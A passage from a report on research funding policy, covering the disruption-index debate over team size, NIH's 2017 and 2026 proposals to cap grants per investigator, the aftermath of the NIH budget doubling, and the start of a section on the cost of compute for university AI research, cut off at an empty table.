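But among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, the researchers found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest that reviewers may favour cautious proposals, or that scientists may feel bound to a plan once an agency has funded it. If so, an agency that merely divided its money into smaller grants might not get more disruptive work.

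### The dispute over the disruption index

Critics argue that the index penalises papers with long reference lists. A longer list gives later papers more references to cite, which raises R and pushes the score towards zero. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) give an extreme case in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA cites 6 works and scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome cites 452 and scores −0.017. The difference in list length accounts for some of the gap in scores.

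Reference lists and teams have both grown over time, which can create a misleading link between team size and disruption. In 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues found that the relationship was tiny after they adjusted for such changes, and turned positive at eight authors. They also object that Wu and colleagues mostly reported percentiles. Since most papers score close to zero, a very small change in the index can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

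Lingfei Wu and two other researchers replied that Petersen's team had counted citations for only five years. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) found the same positive relationship with a five-year window, but a negative one with a window of ten years or more.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested how much such choices mattered by running 320 versions of the analysis. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 of them and significantly more disruptive in 38. Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 versions they considered most defensible, all of which counted citations for at least ten years and compared papers by the same author. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of these.

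The disadvantage of larger teams was very small, however. On average, a paper by two authors scored about 5% of a standard deviation higher than a paper by seven. The gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was about six times as large. Leibel and Bornmann question whether such a small effect matters for policy, and they did not test whether the index measures disruption.

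Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, tested the index on 1,469 papers that experts had recognised through prizes and similar honours. A perfect index would always score a recognised paper above an ordinary one. *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year scored higher than ordinary papers only 26% of the time, and Nobel-winning papers did so 73% of the time.

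They also randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those in single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for 2 years or 30. This strongly suggests that differences in the length of reference lists produced much of the original result, though the deletions also changed which earlier works the index considered.

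Huang and Xie then proposed an index that compares a paper with its references one at a time and averages the scores. Recognised papers scored higher than ordinary ones at least 94% of the time, and the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

But the new index also gives higher scores to papers with many citations. Suppose 100 papers cite a reference in a new paper, and one in five of the papers that cite the new paper also cite that reference. The new paper scores 0.06 if it has 10 citations and 0.46 if it has 200. Prize-winning papers tend to have many citations, so they would score well even if the index measured disruption poorly. Larger teams' papers also tend to have more citations. Lin's team adjusted for citations, as did Leibel and Bornmann, but Huang and Xie's main comparison did not. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a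 paper's popularity should count as part of its disruptiveness.

### A paper's authors are not a laboratory's budget

Even if everyone agreed about team size, funders could not infer from that whether to make laboratories smaller or larger, because a paper's authors may be only part of one laboratory or may come from several. A laboratory of 20 people may publish papers with four authors each, and five laboratories of four may together publish one paper with 20 authors. In Cook and colleagues' British survey, even PIs with no group published papers with many co-authors.

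A limit on grants could even make author lists longer. If no laboratory could afford a large project alone, several might combine their grants and publish together. Average laboratory size would fall while average team size rose, and neither measure could be used to judge whether the limit had helped.

Commentators have nevertheless used the study to discuss grant size. In The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*, John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, connects the study to the debate over whether to fund one large project or give many researchers modest grants. He argues that small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. That seems plausible, but a PI with a large budget can also assign small teams to risky projects.

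James Evans, a co-author of the 2019 study, recommends in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders act like venture capitalists and back many "smaller and largely disconnected efforts". In the earlier arithmetic, two laboratories have the advantage only if they depend on different ideas. One laboratory with six projects on different ideas could have more independent chances of a breakthrough than six laboratories pursuing the same fashionable idea.

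### How Nobel-winning work was funded

Nobel Prizes avoid some of the problems with citation indices because a committee judges the work itself. Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same decade and broad field. This suggests that breakthroughs don't come mainly from very small teams, but it doesn't show how much funding the laureates had.

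Tatsioni, Vavva and Ioannidis (2010), in *Sources of funding for Nobel Prize-winning work*, checked 93 papers behind the science prizes of 2000 to 2008 and found that 65 listed at least one funder. Acknowledgements are often incomplete, so the other 28 may also have had funding. A list of funders also does not show whether a laboratory was rich or poor for its time.

According to Rice University's *Nobel history illustrates gap in grants to young scientists* (2012), several Nobel laureates told researchers that NIH had rejected their proposals for the work that later won them the prize. Their experience weakens the case for concentrating money on the scientists whom reviewers prefer, and makes a second, independent chance at funding more valuable. But their accounts are weak evidence of how often reviewers are wrong, because the sample excludes scientists whose rejected ideas came to nothing.

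Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study* describes a study of nearly 3,000 prize-winning research topics that had NIH funding. The study found that these topics received no more NIH money than similar topics without prizes, either before or after the award, so extra NIH money does not seem to explain why they won. Within each topic, though, the money might have gone to one large laboratory or to many small ones.

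## Attempts to cap grants per investigator: NIH in 2017 and 2026

On 2 May 2017 Francis Collins, then NIH's director, announced that the agency would limit the total support one PI could hold. He withdrew the plan five weeks later. NIH proposed a simpler cap in June 2026 but had not announced a decision by early December. Both times NIH cited studies showing diminishing returns. Many critics shared its aim of funding more scientists but disagreed about how to tell when a PI has too much support.

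### The limit of 21 points

Collins described the biomedical workforce as "dangerously out of balance". Late-career scientists were the only group whose share of NIH grants was rising. Collins said NIH would pursue the limit whatever happened to its budget.

NIH planned to add up each PI's points on the Grant Support Index (GSI), which gave 7 points to an R01 with one PI and 4 to a small R03 grant. According to *Gender Disparity in National Institutes of Health Funding Among Surgeon-Scientists*, P01s and other large awards also scored 7 or more. NIH used points because a limit in dollars would be unfair to fields where research is expensive. It set the maximum at 21 points, equal to three R01s.

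If a university applied for a new grant for a PI with more than 21 points, it would have had to explain how the PI would get back under the limit if the application succeeded. No one would have lost existing grants immediately. NIH expected the limit to affect about 6% of its investigators and to free enough money for about 1,600 new awards. Wahls, who wanted a much stricter limit, called that a trivial increase for an agency with almost 50,000 competitive grants.

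Collins cited eight sources for his claim that each increase in a PI's support adds less output than the last. One was the British survey by Cook and colleagues, but it had found that each new member of a group added about the same number of papers. Outside NIH, FASEB had recommended a limit in 2015, as had participants at a meeting on biomedical research at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

### Objections and withdrawal

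Emma Meagher, then president of the Association for Clinical and Translational Science, wrote in *Remembering the impact of our collective voice* (2017) that support for the 2017 cap was tentative from the start and weakened as people studied the details. Her association wanted more money for young scientists but opposed NIH's method. Critics feared that the cap would discourage team science, complex trials and research networks, and weaken support for training and infrastructure, according to FABBS's *NIH Scraps Grant Support Index, Announces Next Generation Researchers Initiative* (2017).

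The points schedule made the worry about team science reasonable. In the early version, a shared R01 counted for 6 points, so a PI with four of them would have had 24 points and exceeded the limit, even if half of each budget went to the other PI. A PI with three unshared R01s would have had 21 points and stayed within the limit, with 50% more money. Meagher recalls that NIH began to make exceptions, including for training grants. These addressed particular complaints, but each one excluded more of a large laboratory's support from the limit.

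Other opponents thought NIH should keep backing its best scientists. The petition *Cap NIH funding for individual Investigators* quotes one who told the *Boston Globe* that a sports team wants the star quarterback "Tom Brady on the field every time". This is a good argument for giving an outstanding scientist a first grant but a weaker one for a third, because the scientist would have to divide their time among three projects.

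Basken (2017) reports in *NIH Abandons Plan to Limit Per-Person Grant Awards* that Collins's advisory panel of about 15 senior academics largely opposed the plan. Collins dropped it at the panel's meeting on 8 June. According to Kwon in *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized*, Collins told reporters that the plan was unfinished and that NIH had not been confident enough in it to continue.

The biologist Mark Peifer, whom Wahls quotes, blamed "a concerted effort by a few very well-funded and powerful scientists" and the failure of everyone else to speak up. The incentives were uneven, because PIs with more than 21 points knew they would lose, while nobody knew who would get the 1,600 new awards. But regardless of who raised it, the problem with shared grants was real.

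### The Next Generation Researchers Initiative

In place of the limit, Collins launched the Next Generation Researchers Initiative. Congress had already ordered NIH to set up such an initiative in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, according to *NCI Awardee Skills Development Consortium (NASDC)*. NIH said it would aim to fund most R01 applications from early-stage investigators that scored in the top 25%, and give extra help to PIs within ten years of their first R01, as DC CFAR's *NIH Launches Next Generation Researchers Initiative* (2017) reports. The initiative helps newcomers by accepting weaker scores from them than from established scientists, but it does not cap any investigator's grant support.

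Kwon reports a cost of $1.1 billion over five years, enough for about 2,400 grants, while FABBS reports $210 million at first, rising to $1.1 billion a year after five years. The FABBS figures are more plausible, because $1.1 billion divided among 2,400 grants is about $458,000 each, enough for only about one year of an R01.

NIH had to find this money within its existing budget. The petitioners pointed out that 70% of NIH-funded scientists had only one R01. They feared that without a limit on the best-funded investigators, NIH might help one small laboratory by taking the only grant from another.

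NIH has since funded more newcomers without a cap. In fiscal year 2026, 1,648 early-stage investigators received R01-equivalent awards, a record and 25% above the ten-year average, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026). Meanwhile, the total number of research project grants fell in both 2025 and 2026, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). But the initiative seems to have done little to reduce the concentration of grants, since the share of PIs with three or more project grants barely changed between 2020 and 2025.

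### A single flexible grant

NIGMS had meanwhile been trying a voluntary alternative, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA). A PI who accepts a MIRA agrees to take no other research funding from NIGMS, and in return gets more stable support and more freedom to change direction. NIGMS set the maximum at $750,000 a year in direct costs for established investigators and $250,000 for early-stage ones, and awards normally last five years.

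If total costs are $1.50 for each dollar of direct costs, those maximums come to about $1,125,000 and $375,000 in total costs. The lower maximum is close to the $400,000 at which Wahls thought the marginal return peaked, but the higher one is well above the $800,000 maximum he wanted, so a MIRA does not necessarily make a large laboratory smaller. A MIRA also limits funding only from NIGMS, so its holder can still win grants from other NIH institutes.

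Wahls suggested that MIRA, combined with a limit on dollars, could serve as a model for all of NIH, but he gave no figures on what MIRA holders had produced. A simple comparison with R01 holders would not show whether the limit helped, because MIRA holders chose to apply and get longer, freer support as well as a different budget. The same problem makes it hard to say why Hughes investigators did well.

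The MIRA does have a political advantage over the GSI, because it gives PIs something in return for giving up the chance of a second NIGMS grant. The GSI would have taken grants away without giving their holders anything.

### The 2026 proposal

NIH issued a new proposal, notice NOT-OD-26-086, on 8 June 2026, exactly nine years after it dropped the GSI. This time it proposed to limit the number of research project grants (RPGs) on which a scientist could be a PI at once to two, three or four. A grant shared with other PIs would count in full for each of them.

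The table gives NIH's estimates for each cap. The last column divides the money by the number of PIs affected, assuming that NIH supported about 35,000 PIs, as it did in 2020.

| Cap | PIs over the cap | Money freed | Share of RPG funds | New awards | Money freed per PI over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grants | 1.2% | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 | $3.0 million |
| 3 grants | 3.6% | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 | $1.6 million |
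| 2 grants | 10.7% | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 | $0.9 million |

The figure for a cap of four grants looks too high. Only about 420 people would be over the cap, and for the figure to be right, each would have to lose an average of $3 million a year while keeping four grants. NIH's 2017 estimate also suggests that the newer estimates are high, since the limit of 21 points would have affected 6% of investigators and freed only 1,600 awards.

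NIH did not explain its calculation. It may have counted the whole budget of a shared grant as freed when only one of its principal investigators was over the cap. Some scientists with many grants may also lead unusually expensive projects.

UCSF's *Proposed NIH Cap on RPGs* estimates that a cap of three would affect 21 awards held by 15 of the university's PIs, or 1.4 awards each. This is lower than NIH's figures imply, which is about 2.4 average-sized awards per PI over the cap. UCSF also warns that public databases can list one award several times, which would lead outside analysts to overestimate the effect.

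NIH described two ways to phase in a cap. Under the main one, a PI over the cap would give up one grant each time another came up for renewal, and could not start a new grant without first making room for it under the cap. The alternative would require everyone to comply within a year, which would free money sooner but could interrupt more research.

Under either plan, a university could keep a surplus grant by asking NIH to approve a different PI. In NIH's example, a scientist with too many grants hands one to an assistant professor in another department. The assistant professor may benefit, but the money stays with the same project at the same university. Each transfer reduces the money available for new awards, so the totals in the table are best read as upper limits.

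### What scientists and institutions told NIH

NIH received nearly 3,300 responses by the 3 August deadline. It classed about 40% as opposed, 32% as mixed, 27% as in favour and 1% as neutral, according to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*. NIH also recorded which limit each group preferred.

| Preferred limit | Supporters | Mixed | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 grants | 51% | 7% | Under 1% |
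| 3 grants | 40% | 32% | 1% |
| 4 grants | 5% | 44% | 33% |
| No cap | 0% | 4% | 50% |

With each group weighted by its size, about 66% of all respondents preferred one of the three caps and about 21% wanted none. A cap of four was the most popular option, at about 29%. So there was more support for some limit than appears from the headline figures, although opponents who chose four may have done so only because it was the least strict cap. NIH warns that the responses are not a scientific survey and reflect only the views of those who chose to reply.

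FASEB (2026) supported a cap of three, with exceptions for shared resources such as biobanks and patient registries. It rejected a cap of four, arguing that this would free only a small fraction of the money. But by NIH's figures, a cap of four would free 63% as much as a cap of three while affecting a third as many PIs. If returns keep diminishing, it would also cut only the grants that add least, a PI's fifth and later ones.

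The Society of General Internal Medicine (SGIM), which represents academic physicians, argued in its *NIH Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) that a cap would penalise proven scientists and harm those who rely on several grants for their salaries. The sample R01 budget described earlier shows how the second harm can happen. It pays $60,000 towards the PI's salary, so a PI who had to raise $180,000 from such grants would need three, however small the laboratory. The problem is real, but it comes from how universities pay their staff, and a funder could address it by letting one grant cover more of the salary.

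The American Association of Immunologists accepted NIH's goals but objected to a "rigid cap" on the number of grants (AAI, 2026). The Association of American Medical Colleges also shared those goals but had significant concerns about the cap's effects on grantees (Dev and Pierce, *AAMC Comments on Proposed Policy to Cap the Number of Grants*).

Sweasy and Pegher, writing for the Association of American Cancer Institutes, asked NIH to examine its own practices first, including paying for several years of a grant at once. If a four-year grant costs $600,000 a year, NIH can start four with $2.4 million this year if it pays annually, but only one if it pays the full cost in advance. The difference shrinks later because grants paid for in advance need no money in the following years. Until then, advance payment could cancel out much of what a cap gained for new applicants.

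### Counting grants or counting dollars

About 750 respondents suggested that NIH should cap dollars instead of grants. Wahls had made the same argument about the 2017 plan in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*. Among investigators who received more than $1 million a year in project grants, only about one in five held more than three such grants, so a three-grant cap would not have affected about 80% of them. Even a two-grant cap would not have affected about half. He estimated that a cap of $1 million a year in total costs would free enough money to fund about 10,000 more investigators.

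The next table applies three rules to four hypothetical PIs. It assumes that an ordinary R01 costs $450,000 a year, an R03 costs $75,000 a year, and PIs who share a grant split it equally. The points come from the early version of NIH's schedule.

| Grants held | PI's share of the money | Limit of 21 points | Cap of 3 grants | Cap of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large R01 | $1,500,000 | Allowed (7) | Allowed | Over |
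| Three ordinary R01s | $1,350,000 | Allowed (21) | Allowed | Over |
| Four R01s, each shared with one other PI | $900,000 | Over (24) | Over | Allowed |
| One ordinary R01 and three R03s | $675,000 | Allowed (19) | Over | Allowed |

In this example, a cap of three grants restricts the two PIs with the least money but not the two with the most. The points work slightly better because they give small grants less weight, but they don't account for the size of an R01's budget and they penalize shared grants heavily. NIH could improve the grant count by exempting small grants, as about 670 respondents suggested, and by counting shared grants only in part, as about 700 suggested.

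A cap on dollars also has drawbacks. A clinical trial may cost far more than a computational biology project and produce knowledge that is at least as useful. A reviewer of Wahls's paper objected to capping total costs because universities with higher overhead rates would have less left for research under the same cap. A cap on direct costs would avoid this problem.

The choice partly depends on why returns diminish. If the main limit is the PI's attention, the number of projects may matter more than their cost, since one expensive trial can take less supervision than four cheap studies. NIH could then require PIs to spend a minimum amount of time on each grant, as about 400 respondents suggested. If every grant required a quarter of the PI's working time, nobody could lead more than four. If PIs instead run out of good uses for money, dollars are the better measure. None of these limits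 would cover money from outside NIH, so a scientist with generous private support could keep a very large laboratory.

### Ways round a cap

Scientists on both sides expected some PIs to keep control of their grants while putting someone else's name on them. FASEB warned that universities might appoint junior researchers as official PIs without giving them real independence. It wanted NIH to require evidence that any replacement PI was leading the work, and to watch for PIs who moved their projects into centre grants, which the cap would not cover.

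PIs could also apply for fewer but larger grants. Under a cap of two, a PI with four R01s worth $450,000 each could combine the work into two grants of $900,000 each and keep the same total funding. NIH says its institutes will examine each proposed budget carefully, which would make this harder. But if reviewers have to control the size of budgets anyway, a cap on the number of grants adds less.

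The rule for counting shared grants also creates incentives. If each grant counts in full, a scientist near the cap has a reason not to join a colleague's project. Established scientists might also stop sharing grants with junior colleagues, as some opponents told NIH. If NIH instead divided each grant by the number of PIs, it would reward scientists for listing more PIs. With a cap of three, a scientist could be a PI on twelve grants if each had four PIs. FASEB therefore recommended basing each PI's share on actual budget, effort or role. This is fairer, but universities would have to document the shares and NIH would have to check them.

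### From an average curve to a rule for one laboratory

A curve of average output can justify moving money even though it is a poor predictor of any one laboratory's output. Suppose 100 PIs each hold a third grant. In 75 laboratories the third grant adds one paper, and in the other 25 it adds five, for an average of two. New investigators would produce an average of three papers with the same money. Moving all 100 grants would raise output from 200 papers to 300, although it would reduce output in a quarter of the cases.

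NIH could do better by exempting the laboratories where the third grant adds five papers. Moving only the other 75 grants would gain 150 papers instead of 100. Exempting 25 laboratories at random would reduce the gain to 75 on average. In this example, exemptions help only if more than half of them go to the laboratories where the third grant adds five papers.

NIH would find it hard to identify those laboratories from their publication records, because a record mostly shows what a laboratory has produced with all its money. A laboratory with an excellent record may add little with its next grant, while a less famous one may have a good project and nobody to carry it out. Arguments for exempting scientists with strong records from a cap are therefore incomplete. Reviewers would need to ask what the PI could not do without the additional grant.

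The average curves also don't show where to set the limit. Returns in the NIH-wide analysis fell gradually, with no sudden drop at 21 points or at three grants. Requiring a better review score for each additional grant would fit that pattern better than a fixed cap. This would extend NIH's existing practice of accepting weaker scores from early-stage investigators. An outstanding third or fourth project could still be funded, but it would have to be clearly better than a newcomer's first project.

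Researchers estimated the curves relating grants to output when PIs had no cap to avoid. Under a cap, PIs may merge projects or change partners, and the curves may no longer hold. Northwestern University asked NIH to begin with a time-limited pilot and publish the criteria for judging it. A pilot that applied to everyone would leave NIH with no comparison group, and changes in its budget could easily hide the effect of the cap. The randomised test that the Good Science Project proposed would avoid that problem.

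## What happens when a whole field's budget rises quickly

A cap on grants redistributes a fixed budget. When the budget grows, the new money can enlarge existing laboratories, create new ones or draw scientists from other subjects. Some may go into higher pay if the number of researchers can't grow as fast as the money.

Existing laboratories can grow quickest, since a PI can hire a postdoc within months, but returns diminish as a laboratory grows. New laboratories avoid that problem if their leaders are as good as the existing ones, but training those leaders takes many years. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that the average age of scientists who won a first R01 grant in 2005 was 42.9. Scientists from other fields already have most of the training, but they may want a lot of money to move.

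### The NIH doubling

Congress raised NIH's annual budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Growth then almost stopped. The budget rose by 3% in 2004 and not at all in 2007, by which time inflation had cut its purchasing power by about 11%.

Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, compared NIH awards in 2003 with the average for 1995–1998. NIH made 47% more awards in 2003, and the average award was 23% larger after inflation. Roughly two-thirds of the growth therefore went into more grants and one-third into bigger ones.

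The extra grants mainly enlarged existing laboratories. According to Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, R01-type awards to first-time winners rose by 175 a year between 1998 and 2003, while awards to previously funded scientists rose by 948. About 84% of the extra awards therefore went to people whom NIH had funded before. The number of postdocs rose rapidly, but the number of PIs barely changed.

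### When growth stopped

The table shows what happened to applicants for R01-type grants.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people new to NIH funding | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
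| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

In 2006 NIH made fewer of these awards than in 1998, although its budget was still far larger in real terms. One reason is that each grant cost more. Another is that NIH pays for most grants over several years, so once its budget is flat it can start new grants only as old ones end. For example, an agency that starts 100 equal-sized four-year grants a year, and whose budget then grows by 15% a year for five years, can start about 265 grants in the fifth year. If its budget then stays flat, it can start only about 169 in the sixth.

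Applications kept rising anyway. *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (The Finch and Pea, 2012) reports that during the doubling, universities had borrowed money to expand and had hired scientists whose salaries depended on grants. PIs who feared losing their laboratories also applied more often. Successful applicants for new grants averaged 1.7 submissions per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, 2012) concludes that researchers ended up spending significantly more time on proposals than before the doubling.

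Young scientists bore much of the cost. Freeman and Van Reenen explain why with a model that economists normally use for investment in factories:

scientists this year = new scientists + (1 − share who leave) × scientists last year

A field of 1,000 scientists that loses 5% a year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To grow by 100 scientists a year for five years, it needs 150 recruits in the first year and 170 in the fifth. It then has 1,500 scientists and needs only 75 recruits a year to stay that size. More than half the openings disappear when growth stops, and the people who trained during the boom have to compete for the rest. If the field took 20 years to grow by the same amount, it would never need more than 100 recruits a year, and that number would fall only to 75 when growth stopped.

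Hur and colleagues found that many postdocs responded to the doubling of the NIH budget by waiting in their current posts. They compared surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003, using postdocs outside biomedicine as a control group. The doubling was associated with about six more months in a biomedical postdoc's current post, and eight more for American citizens. Freeman and Van Reenen expected at most 20–30% of postdocs in the 2000s to get academic research posts, whereas about three-quarters had found academic jobs in the 1970s. That decline began long before the doubling, but NIH did not use the new money to reverse it. Ten years after the doubling ended, the proportion of laboratories with young leaders was little more than half what it had been in 1998, according to Pacific Standard's *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health*.

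Rapid growth can also waste money while it lasts. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that the disruption from hiring, moving and buying equipment rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion. If it rises with the square of the speed, building five laboratories in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while building one a year for five years causes a total of five. They advise choosing a sustainable level of research and approaching it gradually.

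### Did the doubling produce more science?

In *Is the NIH budget saturated?*, Sachs counted papers by keyword, compared the United States with countries whose research budgets had not doubled, and found no jump in American papers. The number of American papers with the keyword "neuron" grew by 2.9% a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2005. The faster rate would have added only about 4% to the number of papers by 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen similarly report that the mix of American papers did not shift towards biology and medicine, even though those fields were getting a larger share of basic research funding.

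An NIH institute director suggested to Sachs that the papers had yet to appear. Sachs replied that the delay would have to exceed ten years, whereas NIH grants last three to five. But this doesn't rule out a delay, because the doubling ended in 2003. By 2005 the last grants it paid for were only two years old, and Sattari and colleagues found that most of the extra papers from new money came in the third year. Sachs also thought it significant that output had not fallen after 2003, but if papers lag behind funding, there was no reason to expect a fall so soon.

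Papers may also be the wrong test. The work NIH was paying for may have become more ambitious, and some of the money went into equipment, trials and training. Freeman and Van Reenen struggled to find clear evidence that the doubling had significantly sped up discovery, though they reported that most scientists believed it had. They could not rule out an improvement, because nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money. Azoulay and colleagues found that extra NIH money for a research area leads to more company patents, which is some reason to think the doubling achieved something. Their finding does not show what happens when every area grows at once and competes for the same staff.

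The survey evidence is also inconclusive. Hur and colleagues estimated that papers per postdoc rose by about 9%, but the change was not statistically significant, with a 95% range from a 3% fall to a 23% rise. They counted papers from the previous five years, many of which came from work that began before the doubling.

### Paying scientists to change subject

A funder that wants a small field to grow can try to attract scientists from neighbouring fields. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated what this costs by studying NIH's requests for applications, which set aside money for topics NIH chooses, often because it has few grants in them. Most NIH grants instead go to projects that scientists propose themselves.

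Myers measured how far each scientist would have to shift topic by comparing the text of a request with the scientist's earlier papers. The similarity score gives most weight to rare terms that appear often in both. He then modelled how the decision to apply depended on similarity, the money on offer and the expected number of competitors.

Scientists' similarity to a topic affected their decision to apply far more than money did. The effect was roughly 100 times as large for a scientist among the closest 1% to a topic as for one at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). To move a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity, NIH had to offer about four times as much expected funding. Myers put this at an extra $1 million a year in a 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of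 science* (2018).

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. In Myers's example, a virologist has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be an unusually close next project. Testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, and many outsiders would consider it the same subject.

Expected funding depends on the odds of winning a grant as well as its size. A scientist with a 20% chance of $300,000 expects $60,000. A funder could quadruple that to $240,000 by offering either a 20% chance of $1.2 million or an 80% chance of $300,000. Dinerstein (2019) reports in the draft of *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* that applicants would accept one more competitor in return for about $80,000 more. A funder with modest grants could therefore attract newcomers by rejecting fewer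 of them, though it would have to accept weaker proposals.

The estimate may be too high for topics that scientists already find attractive. NIH staff told Myers that they used these requests to fill gaps, and some gaps exist because few people want to work on those topics. Myers also found that the scientists who took targeted grants seemed more productive, possibly enough to outweigh the extra cost.

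Getting scientists to stay on a topic is harder. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) cites Myers's finding that grantees' papers were close to the target topic at first but drifted away after a few years. Mancuso and Broström studied 21 targeted calls by a Swedish foundation between 2011 and 2018. Applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic more than similar scientists who had not applied, but winners shifted no more than losers. Writing the proposal may have changed applicants' interests, or they may already have been heading that way, in which case the foundation was paying for a change that would have happened anyway.

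For a small field, these results favour recruiting people before they specialise. An extra $1 million a year would pay NIH's benchmark stipend for about 16 new postdocs. But they would need supervisors, and a small field has few, so it may first have to pay the premium for some established scientists and promise them support for long enough that they don't return to their old fields. Case studies of young fields by Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, found that funding workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres often works. Most of these studies were quick and impressionistic, so they are better evidence that such methods can work than of how much the methods achieve per dollar.

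### Can a field have too many papers?

Money can also make a field so large that good ideas go unnoticed. Chu and Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014 in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). In years when a subject published more papers, its most-cited works were harder to displace. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 when a subject published 1,000 papers, and 0.74 when it published 100,000.

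Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to famous papers, which discourages authors from producing work that differs much from those papers. New ideas may also divide readers' attention so much that none spreads through the whole field.

They also used the disruption index, the measure at issue in the dispute over team size. The table gives the share of papers that rank in the top 5% across all subjects, and that share multiplied by the size of the field.

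| Papers in the field per year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of its papers that are disruptive falls steeply, but the number of disruptive papers keeps rising. A field with ten times as many papers has about four times as many disruptive ones at first, and later only 1.7 times as many. These are fairly severe diminishing returns for a whole field, but they don't show that a smaller field would make more progress in total.

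Longer reference lists in large modern fields may distort the disruption figures, as they may have done in the research on team size. The stable citation rankings do not depend on the disruption index, but they can also mislead. A paper describing a way to measure protein has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, yet Chu and Evans accept that the field has advanced since then.

A field's age is another possible explanation. New fields may explore many directions while they are small, then settle on a productive set of ideas and grow because of it. Chu and Evans cannot rule this out, although size still mattered after they allowed for time.

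Chu and Evans's warning applies only weakly to a small field. On their fitted curve, the share of papers with a positive disruption score falls from 49% to about 42% when a field grows from 1,000 to 2,000 papers a year, so the number of such papers still rises by about 70%. Researchers who disagree about their field's basic questions also have less of a canon to defend. The field might acquire a canon too early if many newcomers arrive at once and all learn the subject from the same few papers, but Chu and Evans did not test that.

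### From a laboratory's elasticity to a field's

A laboratory's elasticity, b, is one ingredient in a field's response to money. If 1% more money brings s% more laboratories, all as good as the old ones, and prices don't change, then:

field-level elasticity = s + (1 − s) × b

With b = 0.5, the result is 0.5 if all the money enlarges existing laboratories, 0.6 if s is 0.2, and 1 if all the money creates new laboratories. If s is 0.2 but pay and prices also rise by 0.3%, less is left for existing laboratories and the result falls to 0.45. It would be lower still if the new laboratories were weaker, and higher if discoveries helped other laboratories. Studies of b cannot be used to estimate any of these other quantities.

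The laboratory studies can suggest what to expect when money mostly enlarges existing laboratories, as it did at NIH. NIH's real funding grew by 40% in the decade before the doubling, or about 18% every five years. It then grew by 76% in five years on the same measure of inflation, which left it about 50% above the old trend. With the elasticity of 0.33 that Mairesse and colleagues found by following PIs over time, the number of papers should have ended up about 14% above trend, or about 7% if NIH supplied half the money behind them. Sachs's "neuron" papers were about 4% above trend in 2005, when much of the work was still unpublished. The disappointing response to the doubling is therefore roughly what one would expect from the laboratory studies, although the comparison depends on a single keyword and a guess at NIH's share.

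## Compute: the gap between university and industry AI research

A biology laboratory that is short of money can hire one postdoc instead of two, but an AI laboratory can't always scale down its experiments in the same way. Some need a minimum amount of compute, the processing power for training, running and studying AI models. Half a training run may not answer the question at all, so returns to funding can rise before they start to diminish. Most universities have too little compute for the largest experiments, while some companies have enough.

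### What a grant can train

AI researchers get most of their compute from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) prices an hour on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, at $2.50. At that price, the $60,000 for equipment in the sample R01 budget buys 24,000 hours, which is not enough to run three GPUs for a year.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, measured how long it would take to pre-train several well-known models on the kinds of GPU that universities own. In pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of data. The table applies the $2.50 price to their times for the Pythia language models on eight H100s. Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The last column is for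 a hypothetical industry team with 1,000 H100s for 30 days, worth $1.8 million.

| Parameters | H100-hours for one run | Cost of one run | Runs on $60,000 | Runs on $1.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
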